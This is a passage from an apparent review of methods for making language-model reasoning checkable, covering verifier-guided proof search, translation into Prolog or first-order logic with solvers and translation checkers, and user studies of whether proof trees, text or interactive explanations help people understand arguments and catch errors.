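However, many of the mistakes were real. One question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room. The model combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" to derive that the person outside can see the one inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain.

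### Searching for a proof with a verifier

When a model that builds such trees step by step is given the statement it has to prove, it tends to take invalid steps to reach it quickly. Without the statement, it produces many valid steps that don't contribute to the proof, as the Iterative version of ProofWriter does. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, gave the model the statement but trained a second model to catch invalid steps.

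Their system, NLProofS, has three parts. A T5 model proposes steps. A separate RoBERTa model, the verifier, receives only a step's premises and conclusion and gives the step a score between 0 and 1. It learned from steps in gold proofs and from automatically generated bad steps. A search program then looks for the proof with the highest overall score, where the score of a conclusion u is:

score(u) = min(score of the step that yields u, scores of its premises)

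The sentences supplied at the start all score 1. Suppose the step from "Anna is enrolled" to "Anna is a student" scores 0.95, and the step that adds R2 and "Anna is not employed" scores 0.9. The proof scores 0.9. The program would prefer it to a shorter proof that left out employment and whose last step scored 0.4.

The program begins with the proof that T5 generates by taking its top-ranked step each time. It then repeatedly picks part of a proof, uses T5 to generate several possible next steps, and keeps any that improve a score. A step's score is the average of the verifier's score and T5's confidence. The search stops when no score improves.

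When the EntailmentBank input included irrelevant sentences, 33.3% of the method's proofs were fully correct, compared with 27.7% for the best earlier system. The share with exactly the right supporting sentences rose from 46.1% to 58.8%. Without the verifier, the method failed completely on RuleTaker.

The overall score is not the probability that the proof is correct. A proof with twenty steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9 overall, but if each step independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the whole proof would be correct only about 12% of the time.

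### Premises from the model's own knowledge

NLProofS still needs someone to supply the sentences. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, had the model write the premises too. They define a model's "belief" simply as a statement that it labels true when it receives it as a question. Entailer, another version of T5-11B, works backwards from each possible answer:

1. It writes premises that might together support the answer.
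2. It scores how likely each premise is to be true.
3. It scores whether the premises would support the answer if they were true.
4. It multiplies these scores to get a score for the proof.

Steps 2 and 3 test different things. An early version of the model generated the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false.

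Suppose Entailer receives the facts about Anna but not R1 or R4, and scores "Anna is a student" at 0.6 directly, without a proof. It could then generate the premises "Anna is enrolled" (0.98) and "People who are enrolled are students" (0.97), with a score of 0.99 for the inference. The proof scores 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94, which is higher than 0.6, so the program keeps it. It then searches for a proof of each premise in the same way, and stops when further steps no longer raise the score.

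On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the answers with the best proofs were right 75.2% and 75.4% of the time. Direct answers from the same model scored 75.2% and 74.1%, so requiring a proof cost no accuracy, although it took about six minutes per question. (Annotators also judged that most of the conclusions in a sample clearly followed.)

In this setup the answer depends on the proofs, because the program picks the answer whose proof scores highest. But a reader still can't see why the model gave "People who are enrolled are students" a score of 0.97.

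Readers can at least see an incorrect premise in a proof graph. Tafjord and colleagues looked at 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct answer was right. False premises caused about a third of these failures, faulty reasoning caused almost half, and flawed questions caused the rest.

### What "valid" means when a model is the judge

On RuleTaker, any correct program will give the same answer on whether a step is valid. In NLProofS and Entailer, a step passes if a trained model gives it a high score. That model was trained on human judgments about what people would infer, and people can disagree. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that defining entailment by what people would infer is imprecise and adds noise to Entailer's training data.

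One of Entailer's proofs claimed that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. Many people would accept that inference if they had never seen a strawberry. Similarly, a model could give a high score to "Anna is a student, so she gets a discount" because students often get discounts, although the step-by-step check described earlier would reject it.

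Entailer also scores the premises it generates, so it may accept its own false statements. NLProofS reduces this risk with a separate verifier, although the prover and verifier learn from the same gold proofs.

*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* raises the related objection that entailment trees don't explain how the sentences in a step lead to its conclusion. Each step is itself a small, unexplained inference problem. The paper criticizes RuleTaker proofs on similar grounds, but readers of those proofs can at least compare the facts with the rule's conditions.

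### Leaving the proof to a solver

Reasoning can again be "valid" in the strict sense if the text is available in logical notation and a solver does the inference. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates the problem into such notation and an ordinary solver solves it. *LINC* (2023) works similarly, but with a theorem prover for first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". LINC's mistakes differed greatly from those of models that reasoned in prose, which suggests that the two approaches could complement each other.

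With a solver, the answer comes from the derivation. Prolog returns "yes" to the question about Anna only if it can derive the discount from the program.

*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a language model use Prolog in this way. The model translates a theory and a question into a Prolog program and a query. The tool runs them and returns the result or a detailed error message, which the model can use to correct the program. It can also return a proof tree. However, every translation in the experiments ran at the first attempt, so the experiments tested neither the repair process nor the proof trees.

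The test problems came from PARARULE-Plus, a synthetic dataset that extends ParaRules with questions that need more reasoning steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a general sample of 400 problems and on 200 problems chosen because they require an unusual reading of "not".

| Model and method | General sample | Unusual "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 98.8 | Not tested |
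| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 100 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 76.2 | Not tested |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 99.8 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 100 | 99 |

Prolog helped GPT-4.1 most, much as a solver helped the open-weight models on NAF-Bench. But the answer to all 200 problems in the last column is "false", so a model that always answered "false" would get full marks. The sentences are also short and regular enough to translate one by one, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary prose.

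The unusual reading is a requirement of PARARULE-Plus, not of Prolog. In this dataset, "not X" in a rule's condition holds if X is absent from the facts stated at the start, even if the rules prove X. A "not" in the question has its usual closed-world meaning. The prompt therefore tells the model to record every stated fact a second time under the label `initially`, and to check only those records when a rule contains "not". R2 becomes:

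`discount(X) :- student(X), \+ initially(employed, X).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `\+` means "cannot be proved".

If we add "Anna is paid" to her theory, R3 proves that she is employed. This version of R2 still gives her the discount because "Anna is employed" is not a stated fact, even though the program would answer "yes" if asked whether she is employed. RuleTaker and ProofWriter use the ordinary reading, under which she loses the discount, so reusing the prompt for those datasets would produce some wrong answers, each with a proof that the program fully supports.

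### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Translation errors can have the same effect. The correct translation of R2 for Anna's theory is:

`discount(X) :- student(X), \+ employed(X).`

Suppose the model leaves out the second condition and writes `discount(X) :- student(X).` For the original theory, Prolog uses R4 to derive that Anna is a student, then uses the faulty rule to derive that she gets a discount. The answer is right, but the proof no longer mentions employment. If we add "Anna is paid", Prolog gives the same answer with the same proof, but the answer is now wrong.

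| Translation of R2 | Original theory | With "Anna is paid" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No |
| Condition about employment left out | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
| Condition kept, but "not" left out | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |

A proof checker that works from the translated program can't detect the problem, because the proof satisfies the faulty rule's one condition and the conclusion follows. The error can only be found by comparing the rule with the English sentence. *Logic-LM* claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

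Testing only the final answers would rarely reveal the missing condition if few students in the dataset had jobs.

### Checking the translation

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks each translated sentence without relying on a language model's judgment. A grammar that linguists wrote by hand finds the possible structures of the English sentence, and a program converts them into formulas. A solver then tests whether the model's translation is logically equivalent to any of these formulas.

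For R2, the grammar should yield a formula with both conditions. The solver compares it with the translation that leaves out employment by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. R2 allows an employed student to have no discount, but the faulty translation does not, so the two are not equivalent.

The system certifies a translation if it matches one of the formulas and rejects it if a complete search finds no match. It labels badly formed translations invalid, and gives no verdict if it can't analyse the sentence or finish the comparison.

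Clark and Katz altered correct translations in small ways, for example by removing a "not" or reversing an implication. FOL-Proof rejected all of the nearly 49,000 altered formulas based on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. It also accepted all the originals, but this is less informative because it had apparently already certified them. In a separate test on the correct ProofWriter translations, it accepted 77.8% and gave no verdict on the rest.

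The three small language models were much less reliable at judging translations. On a new set of longer sentences, the best of them accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but also about half of the wrong ones. All three were older models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

The researchers then used FOL-Proof to decide which translations a program could reason from. The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of answered questions that were correct.

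| Translations used | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first that the program can run | 76.5 (85.2) | 85.3 (88.4) | 51.1 (98.6) |
| Certified if possible, otherwise unchecked | 79.0 (88.0) | 92.8 (96.1) | 87.4 (100) |
| Certified only | 25.5 (100) | 70.2 (100) | 56.7 (100) |

Using only certified translations produced no wrong answers but left about three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. A single uncertified sentence blocks a question. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of certification, a theory of 20 sentences would be fully certified only about 36% of the time.

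When FOL-Proof rejects a translation, it can also help the model repair it. In a test on 500 rejected translations, telling the model to try again fixed only 4.8% within three attempts. A short description of the problem raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model the formulas from the grammar raised it to 62.6%, but those formulas leave the model with hardly anything to translate.

A certificate doesn't guarantee that the translation has the intended meaning. The grammar allows "Some student is not employed" to mean that no student is employed, which few people would intend, and FOL-Proof certified several such translations. A formula for R2 also doesn't settle whether "not employed" requires evidence or just a lack of proof, because that depends on the reasoning program. Clark and Katz had to adjust the conversion rules for each dataset, so new kinds of text would need further work.

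### Prose with unstated premises

Even a perfect translation of Anna's theory would not restore the deleted rule R4. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) combines translation with a search for missing premises. It takes a model's finished chain of thought and translates it into first-order logic one step at a time. A solver checks whether each step follows from the steps and premises accepted so far. If the step neither follows from them nor contradicts them, a language model looks for further premises in the source text or in common sense, and the solver checks the step again.

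Suppose R1 and R4 are missing and a model writes "Anna is enrolled, so she is a student. She is not employed, so she gets a discount." The system could process this as follows:

1. "Anna is enrolled" follows from F3, which the language model finds in the text.
2. "Anna is a student" does not follow yet. The language model proposes the common-sense premise that anyone who is enrolled is a student, and the step then follows.
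3. "Anna is not employed" does not follow either, because first-order logic has no negation as failure. The language model has to find a premise for it, or the system marks the step as ungrounded.
4. If the third step passes, "Anna gets a discount" follows once the language model adds R2 from the text.

This effectively recovers R4, but labelled as common sense rather than as part of the text. A reader who knows that the college also enrols staff on training courses could reject it.

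Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on ProofWriter and two collections of more ordinary text, BioASQ (questions about biomedical research) and SARA (questions about tax law).

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

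Passing the check was good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter, but weak evidence on BioASQ. Most reasoning chains about ordinary text failed, including many with right answers. Without the search for premises, only 0.6% of tax-law chains passed. When the model received the errors and revised its reasoning, the pass rate rose by a relative 46% on average.

VeriCoT builds its proof after the chain of thought and answer have been written, so the proof is post hoc, unlike one that a solver uses to find the answer. The added premises may also be wrong. Another language model judged about 84% of the common-sense premises for tax law to be acceptable. A solver can't determine whether the rest are true, because it only tests what follows from them.

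## Do proofs help people understand and check an answer?

A solver can't check whether an added premise is true, so a person has to. Studies of whether proofs help people do this have measured three outcomes: which explanation people prefer, how well they understand the argument, and whether they catch a wrong answer.

For example, a reader could like the explanation "Anna is a student, and students get discounts" because it is short, and repeat it accurately, but not notice that the answer is wrong if Anna is paid.

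### Entailer against Macaw

Tafjord and colleagues compared proofs from Entailer, which writes its own premises and scores them, with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering model. Six annotators from the researchers' institute judged 100 pairs of explanations without knowing that two systems had produced them. The annotators found that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and in 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's explanations by 57% to 23%.

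The study measured preference and perceived quality. All 100 questions had been answered correctly, so there were no wrong answers to catch.

The comparison between Entailer and Macaw also provides little evidence about format. Entailer's proofs had only one step each, so they gave readers hardly any structure to follow. Their content differed from that of Macaw's explanations, and Entailer's filtering of low-scoring proofs could explain the whole difference. To test the format alone, researchers would have to present the same premises and steps once as a graph and once as prose.

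### The same proof as a tree and as text

*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies that come close to testing this question. They used proofs in description logic, a family of formal languages for defining categories, common in medical terminologies. The researchers wrote the proofs by hand but kept them close to what automated reasoners produce. Each text version gave the steps of the proof tree one after another, in sentences joined by words such as "since" and "therefore".

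*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) describes the first study in more detail. Sixteen students with some knowledge of logic worked through four proofs of surprising conclusions, for example that amputating a finger counts as amputating the hand. Each student saw one proof as a long tree, one as a short tree, one as a long text and one as a short text. They rated the short proofs as easier than the long ones in both formats. In a final ranking from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult), the median was 1.5 for short trees, 2 for both short texts and long trees, and 3.5 for long texts.

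These ratings measure how easy a proof seems, which is not the same as understanding it. The students also explained the proofs aloud on camera, and a logic expert judged the recordings. The researchers excluded one participant who had rated the proofs as easy without understanding them.

The third study tested understanding directly, with 173 people recruited online. The proofs used invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants had to decide, for example, which statement could replace a step or which parts of a summary were wrong. Each person worked with a static tree, an interactive tree, a static text and an interactive text.

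People ranked the trees as easier to understand than the texts, but they did not answer the questions any better with the trees. The ratings they gave right after each proof did not differ clearly between the two formats either. The average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the test may have been too hard to show much about which format helps.

The fourth study therefore used simpler proofs and gave each of its 108 participants only trees or only texts. The average score was still 2.3 out of 6. A general reasoning test had predicted performance in the previous two studies but did not in this one, and the researchers stopped their analysis there. They also suspect that some online participants rushed, since several finished in under 15 minutes. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that people like short trees, but only weak evidence that trees and texts are equally easy to understand.

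A clear structure might not help readers if it separates related information. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues gave students mathematical proofs in a format designed to improve comprehension. Some students valued the format's summaries, but many complained that the proofs "jumped around" and that they had to search different parts for related information. A proof graph's arrows show where a premise comes from, but readers of a large graph may still have to follow them across the page.

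### How long should a proof be?

Merging steps can shorten a proof. In Anna's case, we could combine R4 and R2 into "If someone is enrolled and not employed then they get a discount" and skip the intermediate conclusion that she is a student. The proof then has one step instead of two, but the reader has to see how the two rules produce the combined rule.

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of condensed proof in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*. They presented Evee, a set of tools that generate proofs for description logics, and interviewed ten people who often work with these logics. The participants compared pairs of proofs and said which was easier to understand. In the first task, six chose the condensed proof, one chose the detailed proof, and three found no difference.

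In another task, seven of the ten people found the individual steps of a more detailed proof easier than those of a condensed one. Some thought a long proof with simple steps was better than a short one with difficult steps, some agreed only up to a certain length, and others preferred the short proof because it gave a better overview. The interviews measured how easy the proofs seemed, and with ten people the percentages are only a rough guide.

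It also matters what a shorter explanation leaves out. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, simplified the proofs of a reasoning system that detects events such as illegal fishing. They used three kinds of simplification, which would affect Anna's proof as follows:

- **Trivial logic.** The explanation no longer repeats that Anna is enrolled because the theory says so, or joins "Anna is a student" and "Anna is not employed" into one statement before applying R2.
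- **Rules.** It leaves out R4 and R2 and gives only the facts and conclusions that they connect.
- **Background knowledge.** It leaves out general facts that the reader probably knows, such as that a college is a place of study.

The researchers turned the results into English and asked people to rate pairs of explanations for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. They analysed the answers of 111 online participants.

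People usually rated the more detailed explanation higher. However, restoring the trivial logic made no clear difference, and 65% of the people who compared versions with and without it said it added no helpful information. Background knowledge did not help in some cases either. For example, one explanation of a heatwave warning included that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25 degrees, which participants considered obvious.

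Participants generally found the rules helpful because they connected the other information. Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. One pointed out that, under the system's definition, "illegal fishing activities" need not involve fish, so the conclusion made no sense without the rule.

This supports keeping R2 in an explanation of Anna's discount. Without R2, a reader could learn that Anna is a student and not employed, but could not check whether the discount has a third condition. However, Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction, and they note that they did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

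### Do experts need a different format?

These studies offer little support for giving graphs to logicians and text to everyone else. In the first tree-and-text study, students with more experience of logic tended to find the proofs easier, but experience did not clearly affect which format they found easier. All 16 students had some training in logic, and a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

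In the third study, the preference for trees came mainly from people who did well on the general reasoning test. Those with lower scores showed no clear preference. Neither group performed better with any particular format, although the difficulty of the questions limits this result too.

Expertise in the subject may matter more than expertise in logic. In Blom and colleagues' study, some members of the general public found background facts useful, but the defence experts did not need them. Similarly, a member of the college staff might need only R2, while a new student might also want to know what counts as being enrolled.

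### Proofs that readers can try out

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results on understanding. Its system uses language models to translate a written mathematical proof into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and links the two versions. A reader can choose a number, see every step worked out with that number, and click on a statement to find the steps it depends on. If the number violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the system marks the steps that fail.

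Sixteen computer science students studied two short proofs with this system and two others as ordinary text with access to Google's Gemini chatbot. They had 15 minutes for each pair and then answered questions from memory.

| Outcome | Explorable proofs | Text and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on comprehension questions (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Comparisons in which an instructor preferred the student's description, first pair of proofs | 77.5% | 22.5% |
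| The same for the second pair | 90% | 10% |
| Proof steps placed in the correct position in a puzzle | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Students who preferred it | 13 | 3 |

The graders did not know which system a student had used. The small difference on the puzzle could easily be due to chance, so the system apparently did not improve the students' memory of the order of the steps, though it did improve some kinds of understanding.

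We can't attribute the improvement to the dependency graph. Students rated the worked examples as the most useful feature, slightly ahead of the links to earlier steps. They tried an average of 10.8 examples with the system but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that the speed of trying examples may have been important, along with the system's novelty and its short examples. They argue that the formal version still contributed to the improvement, because it made quick exploration possible.

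Showing the links between steps may not be enough to help people understand a proof. In the 2010s, researchers tested "e-Proofs", videos that marked which earlier statements supported each line of a proof. According to Kambhamettu and colleagues, students liked the videos, but their measured comprehension did not improve.

The students in the 2026 study also had correct proofs to read, so the study did not test whether they would catch a mistake. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a formal basis could give errors "unwarranted credibility". Any mistranslation, such as the version of R2 without its employment condition, carries this risk.

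### Catching a wrong answer

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, ran a controlled experiment on how well people detect errors in explanations of school maths problems. Most of the explanations contained a deliberately inserted error. Each of the 125 participants reviewed ten explanations in one randomly assigned format, decided whether each was correct, and located the faulty step if it was not.

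| Format | Error detection rate | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph did best, but the arrows don't account for all of its 12-point lead over ordinary text. All the interactive formats also had colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem. Interactive text, which had these features but no graph, beat ordinary text by 7 points. The graph's 5-point lead over interactive text could be due to chance, because with only about 31 people per format, the margin of error on that difference is at least 6 points.

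These graphs also differ from proof graphs in that their nodes are quantities, such as the number of tiles in a bathroom, and their edges are calculations. A reader can check a multiplication on its own, unlike a negation-as-failure step such as "Anna is not employed". Because nine tenths of the explanations in the researchers' collection contained an error, the results are weak evidence of how often people would wrongly reject correct reasoning in ordinary use.

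*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that is closer to proof graphs because it links premises to conclusions. It uses a language model to work out which steps in a finished chain of thought depend on which, and it marks possible errors and every step that rests on them. Sixteen people tried it. One, a mathematics student, started from the final answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the marked links back to a subtraction in which the model had not reduced a digit after borrowing from it. Another found that a model had first given some baseball statistics with the caveat "but I'm not sure" and later used them as established facts.

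These cases show how links between steps can help a person find an error, but they don't show whether the same people would have found it in plain text. Readers also need to check ReasonDiag's warnings. In a test on 13 chains of thought, it marked 80% of the faulty sentences on average, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer of the errors (66%), but a larger share of its warnings were correct (43%).

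A brief literature search found no controlled test of whether people catch more of a language model's errors with a proof graph over facts and rules than with free text. Researchers could run one by adding "Anna is paid" to the theory, keeping the model's answer that she gets the discount, and showing the same faulty argument to one group as a graph and to another as prose. They would also need to include correct answers to see whether either format makes people too suspicious.

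A third group could receive only the sentences the proof cites, which is essentially a highlight. Alrabbaa and colleagues expect a larger difference between a full proof and such a list than between a tree and a text. The theory would also need to be longer than Anna's, because most readers would probably notice R3 among only four rules, whatever the format.
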